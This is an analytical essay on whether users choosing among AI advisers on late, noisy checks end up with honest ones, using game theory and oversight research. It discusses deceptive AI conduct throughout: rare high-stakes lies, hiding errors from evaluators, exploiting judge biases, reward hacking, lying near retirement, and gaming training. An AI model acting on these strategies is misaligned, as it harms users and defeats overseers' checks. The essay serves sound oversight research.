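# Can competition among AI advisers favour honesty when human checks are late and imperfect?

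## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

An AI adviser is an AI system that tells a user what is true or what to do. The user, a person or an organisation, acts on the advice and can keep the adviser or replace it. People mostly want advice on things they could not work out alone, so they usually cannot judge it when they receive it. A check is any later event that gives evidence about whether the advice was honest, such as the tax office rejecting a deduction or an auditor finding an error in the accounts. Much advice is never checked, and an honest adviser can fail a check through bad luck. The question is whether users who choose among advisers on such late and imperfect evidence would still end up mostly with honest ones.

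A commenter on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, thought they probably would. The comment appears under *The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) posted on 5 August 2025. MIRI argues that building AI more capable than any human with today's methods would most likely cause human extinction, because developers cannot reliably give such a system the goals they intend.

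Roko Mijic replied that outcomes depend less on the goals of any single system than on how many agents deal with one another under markets and laws. On Mijic's account, a firm can behave better than the people inside it. Most people work for pay rather than out of pure devotion to the customer, but customers still get served. If a cat-food company stopped making cat food to stage a military coup, it would lose business to rivals who kept trying new flavours, and the police would probably stop the coup.

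Another commenter raised two difficulties. Many AIs might be copies of a few scheming models that share goals and collude. And once AIs are so far ahead that humans cannot understand what they do, even with help from other AIs, it looks hopeless to give them incentives. The follow-up on Mijic's side answered that people will have personal AI representatives well before that point, much as they now have lawyers and financial advisers. It then proposed that if users have a choice of advisers and an "imperfect and delayed information channel" about which are faithful, they will probably still choose the faithful ones more often. The proposal is only one sentence long and doesn't specify how imperfect or delayed the channel can be before the claim fails.

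The objector's answer was a thought experiment. Two AIs have each learned something about the world from vast experience and reflection, and neither can justify it except by pointing to that experience. They contradict each other on this matter and agree on everything that humans can check. Whom should the humans trust? The reply was that advisers will build up track records, and that people can check the vast majority of claims eventually, at some cost. (The thread also argued over whether such a pair could exist, one suggestion being AIs that agree about the next three months and disagree about the next five years.)

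The reply does not fully answer the objection. An adviser's record on checkable claims helps us judge its uncheckable ones only if honesty about the checkable claims makes honesty about the others likely, and that depends on why the adviser was honest.

### What an AI knows and what it reports

The thread's dispute belongs to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks that humans cannot reliably judge unaided. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) compares the human supervisor, in the extreme case, to a hunter-gatherer weighing the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. The hunter-gatherer is intelligent but has no way to check the claim. One family of remedies gives the human judge help from other AIs. Another is debate, in which developers train AI systems on a game of argument meant to make honest, accurate answers win.

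In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) chose scalable oversight for training honest AI as the initial focus of its alignment team. The team started with honesty because a deceptive system can hide the information its overseers need, and because many routes to large-scale harm involve deception. An honest system can also help prevent other kinds of harm, because people can ask it whether a plan is dangerous and use the answer.

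Getting an honest answer from a system that knows more than its questioner is difficult. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) starts with the question of what happens when someone breaks a mirror. A weak language model answered that the mirror is broken, while a more advanced one answered that seven years of bad luck follow. Language models learn by imitating human text, and humans write about the bad luck, so a model that imitates them more closely can give a less truthful answer.

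Rewarding a model for correct answers does not reliably make it honest, because trainers can reward only what they believe is correct. A model that tells the truth and one that says whatever the questioner will believe score equally well when the questioner is right, and the second scores better when the questioner is wrong. Even if the training data contains no mistakes, Astral Codex Ten points out, it gives the model no reason to prefer one policy over the other. Asking the model whether it is completely honest would not reveal the problem, since the second model would also say yes. Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows despite these difficulties. The knowledge is called "latent" because it is inside the model but does not show in its answers.

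Users who choose among advisers are in much the same position as those trainers. If they keep the adviser whose advice sounds right, they reward agreement with what they already think. The proposal on LessWrong needs checks that are based on evidence from the world and can contradict the user's opinion.

A check could test whether an adviser is honest or whether its advice is right. An honest adviser reports what it believes, including its uncertainty, and can still be mistaken. A deceptive adviser tries to make the user believe something it does not believe, when this serves its aims. Neither definition depends on whether the advice is right. Evans and colleagues make the same distinction. In their example, an AI that calls a shape in the sky a bird is honest if it believes that the shape is a bird, and truthful if the shape is a bird. They recommend enforcing truthfulness, partly because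 nobody is sure what it means for an AI system to "believe" something. They also worry that if overseers test only for honesty, an AI that gains from saying something false has an incentive to come to believe it. They call this strategic delusion.

A user who picks advisers by their record may choose a dishonest one, because checks mostly measure whether advice was right, and that depends as much on ability as on honesty. In an invented example, an honest adviser of middling ability gets 80 questions in 100 right. A deceptive rival knows the answers to 95 but lies about five of those, so it gets 90 right. Anyone comparing the two records would choose the deceptive adviser, even though its five lies may well concern the questions where the most money was at stake.

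### Three meanings of "selecting for honesty"

The claim that competition selects for honest advisers can mean at least three different things. People easily confuse them, partly because all three can apply to the same product.

One is sorting, in which advisers have fixed characters and users move towards the better ones. Suppose an honest and a deceptive tax adviser start with 100 clients each. Over a year, 5 of the honest adviser's clients and 15 of the deceptive adviser's run into a problem that makes them switch to the other adviser. The honest adviser then has 110 clients and the deceptive one 90, although neither adviser has changed.

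Discipline works on an adviser that has no fixed character and stays honest only because it wants to keep future business. Suppose it earns 10 a month from a client and could gain an extra 50 from one lie, by steering the client into an overpriced fund for a commission. The client always finds out within the month and leaves. Whether the lie pays depends on the adviser's discount factor, the value it puts today on one unit of income a month from now. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later months are worth 9, 8.1, 7.29 and so on, for a total of 90, so the adviser stays honest. At 0.8 the total is only 40, so it lies. If the client finds out only half the time, an adviser with a discount factor of 0.9 lies too, because it expects to lose 45 and gain 50.

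In training selection, verdicts on advice change the adviser itself. This is usually done through reinforcement learning, in which a system's answers are scored and the system is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. For example, a medical adviser asked about a mole might say "probably harmless, but have a doctor look at it", or simply "harmless". If reviewers approve of the hedged answer 60% of the time and the unhedged one 70% of the time, training will push the adviser towards the unhedged answer, whatever the model's own estimate of the risk. This can happen without any client leaving or any adviser weighing this month's income against next month's.

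Evidence for one of these mechanisms is poor evidence for the others. A study showing that customers leave bad advisers supports sorting, but it would not show that any adviser improves under pressure. Sorting also needs honest advisers in the market to begin with. If every adviser has the same fault, users gain nothing by switching. Discipline can improve even a thoroughly selfish adviser, but only on questions where a lie would probably be discovered and penalised. Training on verdicts can create new faults. Evans and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning on clicks could produce falsehoods tailored to attract clicks, perhaps without the developers knowing.

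The force of the objection about uncheckable claims also depends on why an adviser is honest. A good record on checkable questions is some reason to trust the adviser on other questions if its honesty is a settled trait, but no reason if it is honest only to avoid losing clients, because that threat disappears when claims can't be checked. An adviser that lies only when it is safe to do so will also look honest, so its record can't show which kind of adviser it is.

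The LessWrong thread contains both readings. The sentence about faithful agents being chosen more describes sorting, while Mijic's point that people serve customers for the pay describes discipline. One participant asked whether the AI representatives would have to share their users' interests internally, or merely profit more from serving users than from exploiting them. The answer was that either would do, or a mixture. That may be true of the outcome, but the two need quite different evidence. AI advisers also differ from most human ones in that the future business belongs to the company that sells the adviser, and the model has a stake in it only if training has given it one.

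### Tools from economics

Economists have studied advisers with their own interests for decades, and a few of their terms are useful here. Cheap talk, which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled in 1982, means messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener cannot verify. An adviser can say "This is the best fund for you" just as easily when it is false. Such messages can still be informative when adviser and user want roughly the same thing. But an adviser that only wants a sale will praise every fund, so a sensible user will ignore what it says.

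That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The user gains nothing by listening to an adviser who praises every fund, and the adviser gains nothing by becoming selective while nobody listens. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and one situation can have several. In the example of the client who leaves after a lie, patient honesty is one equilibrium, but there is another in which the client expects lies and ignores all advice. A proof that honesty is *an* equilibrium therefore does not show that the parties will reach it.

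Bayesian persuasion, from a 2011 model by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, changes one assumption. The sender commits in advance to a rule for what it will reveal, and the receiver knows the rule. Suppose that 30 of 100 products suit a user, who buys whenever the odds are at least even. Without advice the user buys nothing, since the odds are only 30%. The adviser, who earns a commission on every sale, commits to recommending all 30 suitable products and 30 of the unsuitable ones. A recommendation is then right half the time, so the user buys all 60 recommended products. The user knows the odds and holds no false belief. But half the purchases are bad, and if a bad purchase hurts as much as a good one helps, the user is on average no better off than without an adviser. So an adviser can put its own interests ahead of the user's by choosing what to reveal, without deceiving anyone in the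 strict sense.

UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, an agenda of open problems, applies these models directly to AI. The institute regards the flattery and deception already seen in frontier models as arguably evidence of strategic behaviour. It asks what a more strategic AI would choose to reveal, how varied and stable the resulting equilibria are, and whether a designer could get more information out of an AI known to be misaligned, for instance by restricting the form of its messages. It also raises a question with little precedent in economics, where the adviser's preferences are normally fixed. Developers can change an AI's preferences in response to what it did, and an AI that knows it is in training may choose its answers to avoid that change.

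In its agenda, UK AISI also asks how the trade-off between safety and usefulness would shift if developers trained AI systems to be myopic, with a discount factor near zero, since a system indifferent to the future has less reason to gather power. In the example of the 50-unit lie, though, only concern for future income kept the adviser honest, so at a discount factor of zero it would take the commission every time.

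## How noisy checks sort honest from deceptive advisers

Sorting is the easiest of the three mechanisms to quantify because the advisers never change. An honest adviser fails a check with probability a, and a deceptive one fails with probability b. The detection gap is b minus a. Honest advisers fail some checks, so a is above zero. A deceptive adviser passes many checks because it has no reason to lie about most things and some of its lies go undetected.

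### What one check is worth

A user who doesn't know whether an adviser is honest or deceptive can update the odds that it is honest after each check. Suppose an honest adviser fails 10% of checks (a = 0.10), a deceptive one fails 40% (b = 0.40), and the user starts at even odds. Each pass multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.90/0.60, or 1.5, and each failure multiplies them by 0.10/0.40, or 0.25. Three passes raise the odds to about 3.4 to 1, and one failure then lowers them to about 0.84 to 1, slightly below where the user started.

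To find the average effect of a check, it helps to take logarithms, because the effects then add up instead of multiplying. If the adviser is in fact honest, the average step per check is

D = a × ln(a/b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two failure rates. It measures how fast evidence against deception accumulates when the adviser is honest. It is zero when a equals b and positive otherwise. For rates of 0.10 and 0.40, it is 0.226. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 that the adviser is honest takes a total of ln(20), about 3.0, so the user needs about 13 checks.

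Thirteen checks is only an average. An honest adviser that fails one of 13 checks ends with odds of 32 to 1, while one that fails two ends with odds of 5 to 1. Honest advisers fail two or more nearly 40% of the time.

The detection gap matters far more than these fluctuations. In the table, a is 0.10 throughout and users check one piece of advice in twenty.

| Deceptive adviser's failure rate (b) | Effect of a pass on the odds | Effect of a failure | Checks to reach 20 to 1 | Pieces of advice |
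|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | × 1.50 | × 0.25 | 13 | 265 |
| 0.20 | × 1.13 | × 0.50 | 82 | 1,600 |
| 0.15 | × 1.06 | × 0.67 | 275 | 5,500 |
| 0.11 | × 1.01 | × 0.91 | 5,700 | 114,000 |

When the gap is small, the evidence from each check is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so halving the gap requires almost four times as many checks to gather the same evidence.

No client will ask a tax adviser 5,500 questions, but a popular AI adviser might answer that many in a few minutes. Users who pooled their results could therefore learn what none could learn alone. Pooling works only if the adviser treats all users alike and its failures reach the shared record.

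### When honest advisers gain custom

The odds apply to a careful user who keeps records. Many people simply leave after a bad experience and otherwise choose whichever adviser appeals to them. This favours deceptive advisers, because they can make their advice as confident and welcome as it needs to be to attract users. The appeal advantage is the extra business that deceptive advice wins this way before any check arrives.

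A simple rule shows what honest advisers are up against. (It is an illustration, and no published model stands behind it.) Honest advisers gain share only if

(share of advice checked) × (custom lost per failed check) × (b − a) > appeal advantage.

Suppose an honest and a deceptive adviser have 1,000 clients each, and every client takes one piece of advice per round. Users check 5% of the advice and always leave after a failed check, so each adviser faces 50 checks. If honest advice fails 10% of checks (a = 0.10) and deceptive advice fails 40% (b = 0.40), the honest adviser loses 5 clients and the deceptive one loses 20. The deceptive adviser still ends the round with more clients if its more pleasing advice attracts over 15 more new clients than the honest adviser does, an advantage of only 1.5% of its initial client base. If the detection gap (b − a) is 0.05, this threshold falls to 0.25%,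 and if only half of the clients who see a failed check leave, it falls to 0.125%.

So the market can move towards deceptive advisers even while the evidence to expose them is accumulating. In the same example, if the deceptive adviser has an appeal advantage of 2%, its market share grows from half to 79% by the time a careful user has received 265 pieces of advice and can tell the two advisers apart at odds of 20 to 1.

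Under this rule, if users checked half of all advice instead of a twentieth, deceptive advisers would need an appeal advantage of 15% per round. Making it easier for users to leave also helps honest advisers, up to the point where every user leaves after a failure. Neither change helps if the detection gap is close to zero.

### The rare lie

A deceptive adviser can keep its failure rate close to an honest adviser's by lying rarely. Suppose it answers 999 questions in 1,000 honestly and lies on the one where it has most to gain. If checks fail 10% of honest answers and 90% of lies, its overall failure rate is 10.08%, against 10% for an adviser that never lies. Telling the two apart at odds of 20 to 1 would take about 850,000 checks, or 17 million pieces of advice if one in twenty is checked. Clients could lose heavily despite the small difference in failure rates. If honest advice is worth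 $10 and the lie costs $100,000, they gain about $10 per question from honest answers and lose an average of $100 per question to lies.

Low rates of cheating are realistic for current models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan, an AI security startup, tested models for reward hacking, in which a model games the scoring of a task instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 4.1%, and models from several other developers cheated more than 10% of the time. Gray Swan warns that agents get many chances to cheat each day in ordinary work, so even a low rate produces frequent dishonest actions.

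Cheating on a task is not the same as deceiving a client, but the cheating rates give a sense of scale. With the checks from the last example, it would take about 600 to distinguish an adviser that lied 4.1% of the time from an honest one, and about 13,700 if it lied 0.8% of the time. Making models more honest therefore makes their records less useful for finding the dishonesty that remains.

The remedy is to concentrate checks on the questions where a deceptive adviser is most likely to lie. Suppose the adviser lies in one of every thousand answers, and all of those lies fall among the 1% of questions with the highest stakes. It then lies in one in ten of its answers to those questions and fails 18% of checks on them. An auditor who checked only those questions would need about 120 checks instead of 850,000. But the auditor has to know which questions the adviser is likely to lie about,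 and high-stakes questions have to be checkable. The scheme would also fail if the adviser behaved well only when it expected a check.

### Choosing the top scorer

Ranking many advisers adds a problem that doesn't appear with only two. If 100 advisers each have a 10% chance of failing any given check, about 12 will have a perfect record after 20 checks by luck alone. A user who picks one of those 12 does no better than if they had picked one of the other 88.

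When the market contains many deceptive advisers, the lucky ones can outnumber the honest ones among advisers with the best records. Suppose there are 10 honest advisers that fail 10% of checks and 90 deceptive ones that fail 15%. After 20 checks each, we would expect 1.2 honest advisers and 3.5 deceptive ones to have perfect records. A user who insists on a perfect record would therefore get a deceptive adviser about three times in four, which is better than the nine in ten of a random choice but worse than people would expect from a perfect record.

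The odds calculation allows for this if the user starts from the right odds. Here the starting odds are 1 to 9 against honesty, and reaching 20 to 1 in favour takes about 477 checks on average, compared with 275 when starting from even odds. It is a mistake to start from even odds just because the adviser tops a league table. A seller could exploit that mistake by launching twenty versions of an adviser and advertising only the one with a clean record. Testing the winner again on fresh questions removes most of this advantage, because luck in the first round doesn't carry over to the second.

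### Checks that favour the deceptive adviser

So far b has been larger than a, but it can also be smaller. The able liar from the earlier example has a failure rate of 0.10, against 0.20 for its less able honest rival. The detection gap is then negative, even though the checks identify right answers perfectly. Under the rule above, with 5% of advice checked, the honest adviser loses 0.5% per round before accounting for appeal. Checking 10% of the advice would double the loss.

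Hiding failures, like ability, can produce a negative gap. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies evaluators who see only part of what an AI did. In its simplest example, an assistant installs software by typing commands. When an installation fails, the assistant can send the error message where the user will never see it. The user sees a clean screen and cannot tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never attempted the installation. If the user optimistically assumes that nothing failed, hiding errors earns a better rating than showing them.

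Lang and colleagues define two errors. Overestimation error is how far the evaluator's estimate of the result exceeds its true value, and underestimation error is how far the estimate falls below it. They then consider a system trained until it earns the highest possible ratings from such evaluators. They prove that if events fully determine what the evaluator sees, a system that falls short of the true best behaviour must show at least one of two faults. One is deceptive inflation, which makes results look better than they are. The other is overjustification, in which the system accepts a worse result in order to make a good impression, for instance by cluttering its output with needlessly detailed logs.

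The proof concerns training, but users who choose among trained advisers by how good the results look rank them by the same flawed score. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) states the general condition that a worse way of behaving can get the top observed score only if the evaluation errs in its favour by enough to make up for its worse results.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest installer succeeds 80 times in 100 and reports all 20 failures. A deceptive one succeeds 70 times and hides 25 of its 30 failures, so users see 95 apparent successes. It actually succeeds 10 fewer times than the honest one, but users overcount its successes by 25, so it wins easily. In terms of checks, a is 0.20 and b is 0.05. The result depends on users believing a screen that shows no errors. Someone who knew how often this installer hid errors would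 not be impressed by such a screen. Lang and colleagues note that the discrepancy disappears for an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the AI behaves, but they call that case unrealistic. Checking would also have little purpose in that case, since the user would already know what the check was meant to find out.

Evaluators can also misjudge work they see in full. Lang and Forré (2025) point out in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* that a person can read every line of an attempted proof and still lack the skill to tell whether it is correct. They also describe a 2017 experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The evaluators sometimes approved when the hand was merely in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp from the camera's angle.

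Lang and Forré propose recording what the evaluator believed and crediting the feedback to that belief. If the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, the approval counts in favour of grasping, not of hovering in front of the camera. Applied to the installer, a good rating for a clean screen would count in favour of working software. This would repair the check in principle, but it requires knowing what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify this exactly. They work out when a less exact model of the evaluator's beliefs would be enough, and suggest building one from a large AI model. The work is theoretical, and if that AI model were deceptive, the same problem would recur in its account of what the evaluator believed.

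### How well people check

Checks that come from the world, such as a rejected tax deduction, don't depend much on what the user believes. But many checks consist of someone looking into the advice, and there the user's belief in the adviser can affect the result. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested this with 106 freelancers, who answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants gave an initial estimate, saw an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, then researched online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. The researchers told them that the AI was right most of the time but not always.

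GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74% after doing their research, so they would have done about as well by accepting every GPT-4 answer without checking it. The half who also received research suggestions from GPT-4 were right on 73%, which was not a significant difference. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

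It is more troubling that the participants grew more confident during the research even when the AI was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI's answer and took this as support. But finding nothing supports an answer only to the extent that the search would have turned up a mistake, and a layperson reading about surgery for 20 minutes may have little chance of finding one. Confidence did rise less when the AI was wrong than when it was right, so there was a positive detection gap between wrong and right answers, but it was too small to improve the participants' decisions.

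Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential result that had looked more hopeful. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people chatting with a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. If cross-examining the model had produced this improvement, longer conversations should have gone better. But on the factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. They did best on these questions when they didn't consult the model at all.

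This pattern fits a simple strategy of answering when you know the answer and deferring to the model when you don't. The strategy beats either party working alone, but it provides no check on the model when the user doesn't know the answer, which is when people want advice. The pattern doesn't prove that everyone followed the strategy, because easy questions also produce short conversations. The pattern did not appear in questions about long stories that participants had no time to read, where they could not have known the answer beforehand.

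These experiments used old models, laypeople and very simple methods of assistance, and the researchers say that experts or stronger methods might do better. Still, the results suggest a problem with a common kind of check. Someone who hears the advice first, trusts the adviser and then looks for problems will pass most of it, so both a and b will be low. If the checker formed an opinion before seeing the advice, the check would at least not start from the adviser's answer.

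### Whether AI can do the checking

If people check advice poorly, other AIs might check it for them. Checking is hardest for advice with no outcome to wait for, such as which research project is worth funding. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, asking which of the two an experienced researcher had preferred. It estimates that other researchers agree with those preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost every other model was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

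The human figure needs some care because the benchmark contains only clear cases. Baig and colleagues had ten researchers rate 135 AI-written proposals on a scale from 1 to 5. Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. After they discussed their disagreements in pairs, agreement reached 68% among the judgements they felt strongly confident about. The benchmark keeps only such judgements, and only where the scores differ by at least two points. Baig and colleagues could apply a stricter measure of agreement to 50 of the 92 pairs, which gave 83%.

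Suppose one adviser always writes the better proposal, and a judge repeatedly compares its proposals with a rival's. If the judge's mistakes are independent, a judge who is right 77% of the time needs about 5 comparisons to identify the better adviser with odds of 20 to 1. A judge who is right 60% of the time needs about 37, and one who is right 53% of the time needs about 416.

The models' mistakes were not independent, though. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, an effect the benchmark averaged out by asking in both orders. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs affected. An adviser that knew about such a bias could write proposals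 to exploit it, and further comparisons by the same judge would only confirm the wrong answer.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and Fable 5. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little and apparently had no web search. Fable 5 did do better with more effort, scoring 48% at its lowest setting and 60% at its highest. It also reached 69% on pairs where the two proposals answered different questions. But general ability doesn't guarantee good judgement here. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the ranking of the models isn't very reliable. The gap between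 the models and the human figure is harder to explain as noise.

Models do much better when they can test their ideas by experiment. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems with measurable results. Each model designed experiments, saw the results and decided what to try next, while a separate fixed model wrote the code. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best. It matched the best human expert's score with less than half the computing power and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The two benchmarks do not contradict each other, because designing experiments and judging proposals are different skills. A model in TasteVal finds out within hours that an idea was bad, while a judge in TASTE never learns whether a verdict was right.

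## How delay weakens the link between lying and losing custom

The lag between a piece of advice and the check on it ranges from hours to decades. A tax office may reject a deduction within a year, while a client who chose the wrong pension fund may not find out until retirement. If advisers have fixed characters, a late check is as informative as a prompt one, and the main harm from waiting is that users follow bad advice in the meantime. Delay does more damage to discipline, the deterrent effect of losing clients, because the further off that loss is, the less it counts against a gain today.

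### What a lie costs the adviser

Suppose a client is worth v per month to the adviser and a lie brings an extra g at once. A check exposes the lie with probability p, in which case the client leaves L months after the lie and never comes back. With a monthly discount factor of d, the custom lost from then on is worth d^L × v/(1 − d) today. A single lie therefore does not pay if

g ≤ p × d^L × v / (1 − d).

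In the first section's example, where an adviser weighed a commission of 50 against a client worth 10 a month, p and L are both 1.

Meeting this condition is necessary for honesty but not sufficient. An adviser that has lied once may be about to lose the client anyway, so it has less to lose by lying again. With a lag of three months, it can tell three lies before the first verdict arrives. We should therefore also consider an adviser that lies every month until a check exposes it. It earns v + g a month for as long as the client stays. The client certainly stays for the first L months, and after that each month brings a verdict on one old lie, which the adviser survives with probability 1 − p. Adding up the discounted income and comparing it with honest income shows that constant lying does not pay if

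g ≤ v × p × d^L / (1 − d(1 − p) − p × d^L).

The table gives both thresholds for d = 0.95, p = 0.5 and v = 1, with checks that never reject honest advice. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from measurements of any real adviser.

| Lag | One lie pays if it brings more than | Constant lying pays if each lie brings more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.5 months' custom | 9.5 months' custom |
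| 3 months | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| 12 months | 5.4 | 1.1 |
| 24 months | 2.9 | 0.39 |
| 60 months | 0.46 | 0.05 |

Suppose a lie is worth six months' custom to an adviser and checks lag by three months. Staying honest forever is worth 20, telling one lie and staying honest afterwards is worth 17.4, and lying every month is worth 25.7. The adviser therefore gains by lying continually, even though it would lose by lying only once.

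At a lag of five years, constant lying is profitable even if each lie brings in only a twentieth of a month's custom. Better detection hardly helps. If checks exposed every lie instead of half of them, the minimum gain per lie that makes constant lying profitable would rise from 0.046 to 0.048 of a month's custom, because the adviser would still collect 60 months of extra income before anyone reacted.

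A discount factor of 0.95 is low for a single month because it has to cover the chance that the client leaves for unrelated reasons. A 1% interest rate and a 4% chance of such a departure each month are enough to produce it. With d = 0.99, the five-year thresholds are 27 months' custom for one lie and 1.2 months' for constant lying. Greater patience therefore deters a single lie much more than it deters constant lying.

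### When later verdicts help

These results assume that honest advice never fails a check. If it sometimes does, delay can have the opposite effect. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares a lower interest rate, a shorter period during which partners cannot change what they do, and a shorter wait before accumulated information is reported. The three changes are equivalent if partners observe each other's actions perfectly. If partners see only noisy signals, a lower interest rate still makes cooperation easier, but a shorter wait for reports makes it harder when the interest rate is already low.

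Clients sometimes punish an honest adviser by leaving after an unlucky failure, and both sides lose when they do. Delay can reduce these losses because it lets clients judge several pieces of advice together and punish less often.

Obara and Bhaskar (2019), in *Reputation and Information Lag*, worked out how much this saves. Their model has one long-lived firm and a stream of customers who each buy once, which is fairly close to an AI adviser and its users. In each period the firm chooses high or low effort, and customers want to buy only if they expect high effort. Let honest trade be worth 1 per period to the firm and let low effort bring an extra G. With a and b as the failure rates of honest and dishonest work, the best average profit the firm can reach in equilibrium is

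1 − G / ((1 + E) × (b/a − 1)),

where E is the expected wait, suitably discounted, before the first verdict on any of its products arrives. The formula holds if the firm is patient enough and the result is positive.

For a = 0.10, b = 0.40, G = 1.5 and a discount factor very close to 1, the firm earns 0.50 per period with no lag, 0.75 with a lag of one period and 0.83 with a lag of two. Undeserved punishment of honest firms accounts for the shortfall from 1. Irregular lags raise earnings less. If half the verdicts arrive immediately and half after two periods, the average lag is still one period, but the firm earns only 0.71.

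With a fixed lag of two periods, customers can judge three pieces of work as a batch and consider leaving only if all three fail. The same threat then applies to all three decisions, and an honest firm risks losing customers in only one of every 1,000 batches.

But the threat is also weak. One lie in the batch raises the chance of three failures from 0.1% to 0.4%. Those extra 0.3 percentage points outweigh a gain of 1.5 months' custom only if the firm's future custom is worth at least 500 months' custom today, which requires a discount factor of about 0.998. In the table above, all future custom was worth 20 months' custom. Few commercial advisers are likely to be patient enough for the threat to work.

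The firm must also know no more about quality than its customers do. In Obara and Bhaskar's model, nobody sees a product's quality before the verdict becomes public. An AI adviser may well know earlier. If one good result clears a whole batch of advice, an adviser that already knows January's advice turned out well can safely lie in February and March.

If a is zero, honest firms lose nothing to bad luck, so there are no such losses for delay to reduce. Bhaskar and Obara (2010) likewise found in *Dynamic Games with Information Lag* that lag often improves efficiency when monitoring is imperfect but never when it is perfect.

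*Delayed-response strategies in repeated games with observation lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2014) shows that cooperation can in principle survive any fixed lag. Suppose users can react to each month's advice only three months later. The parties divide the calendar into three "threads", one containing January, April, July and October, and the other two starting in February and March. Each month, they respond only to results from earlier months in the same thread, which have all arrived by then. Each thread is therefore an ordinary game without lag, except that three months pass between rounds, so the discount factor between rounds falls from d to d³.

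The longer the delay, the more patient the adviser must be to stay honest. The adviser tempted by the 50-unit commission stays honest at a discount factor of 0.83 or more when the client finds out within the month. If the client can react only after three months, the adviser needs a factor of at least 0.94. With a five-year delay, it needs 0.997, so income 19 years away still counts for half as much as income today. Fudenberg and colleagues also extend their result to lags with no upper limit and to signals that never arrive, under stricter conditions on how accurate the signals are or how the players communicate.

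### Which adviser the verdict is about

In the same model, every signal carries a timestamp, so players know which period it concerns. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of friends who post each other gifts, where the postmark shows when each gift was sent. Without timestamps, they note, it is unclear how players should interpret a signal if behaviour changes over time. An AI adviser's behaviour can change a great deal because companies replace their models within months. Baig and colleagues tested Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026, and Gray Swan's cheating tests later that year covered Fable 5.2. A verdict that arrives five years late will almost always concern a version that nobody uses any more.

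Verdicts on an old version of an adviser become weaker evidence about the current one each time the company replaces the model. Suppose the verdicts imply odds of 20 to 1 that the old version was honest. Suppose also that each new version has a 20% chance of getting a new character, drawn at random from a pool in which half are honest, and otherwise keeps its predecessor's. After one replacement, the odds that the current version is honest fall to about 6 to 1. If the company replaces its model every six months, they fall to 1.2 to 1 after five years, and the old verdicts are then almost no help in judging the current version. The 20% is invented, and users have no easy way to estimate the true figure.

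Users could judge the company's record instead of the model's. A company usually outlives its models and can lose all its customers over one model's lies, so it has reason to care about late verdicts. But the risk of losing customers restrains the model only if the company can detect the lies before users do, or has trained the model to avoid driving customers away. If nobody can detect a lie for five years, the company must wait as long as its customers to find out.

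An adviser that wants to stay in use loses its reason to be honest as retirement approaches. With the table's values and a lag of three months, an adviser that expects to continue indefinitely finds a single lie worthwhile only if it gains more than 8.6 months' custom. Six months before a known retirement date, the threshold falls to 1.2 months, because a client who leaves takes away at most three months' custom. In the last three months, every lie is worthwhile, and some simulated sellers do plan to cheat before leaving.

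An end date known to everyone makes the problem worse. Users will stop trusting an adviser in its last three months, so their custom in those months becomes worthless to it. Nothing then deters it from lying in the three months before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period, back to the first day. An uncertain end date avoids this collapse and acts like a lower discount factor.

Changing identity limits an adviser's loss in a similar way. If an exposed adviser can relaunch under a new name and win back as much custom within four months, it loses at most four months' custom by lying, and the threshold for a single lie falls from 8.6 to 1.6. Users can counter this by distrusting all newcomers for longer, but honest newcomers would then lose custom too.

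### Three months against five years

In the cases so far, a verdict eventually arrives. The LessWrong thread raised a harder case, in which the user must decide before it does. Two AIs agree on every prediction that people can check within three months, but disagree about what an action will lead to in five years. Their records on the short-term predictions are identical, so those records can't help the user choose between them.

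One participant replied that the user can search the interval for the earliest point where the AIs' predictions differ. If two AIs care which of them the user believes, they presumably expect different outcomes, so the user can ask both what they predict for the halfway point. If their answers differ, the user looks for an earlier difference in the first half, and if they agree, the user looks in the second half. Each step halves the remaining interval, so about six questions narrow five years to one month.

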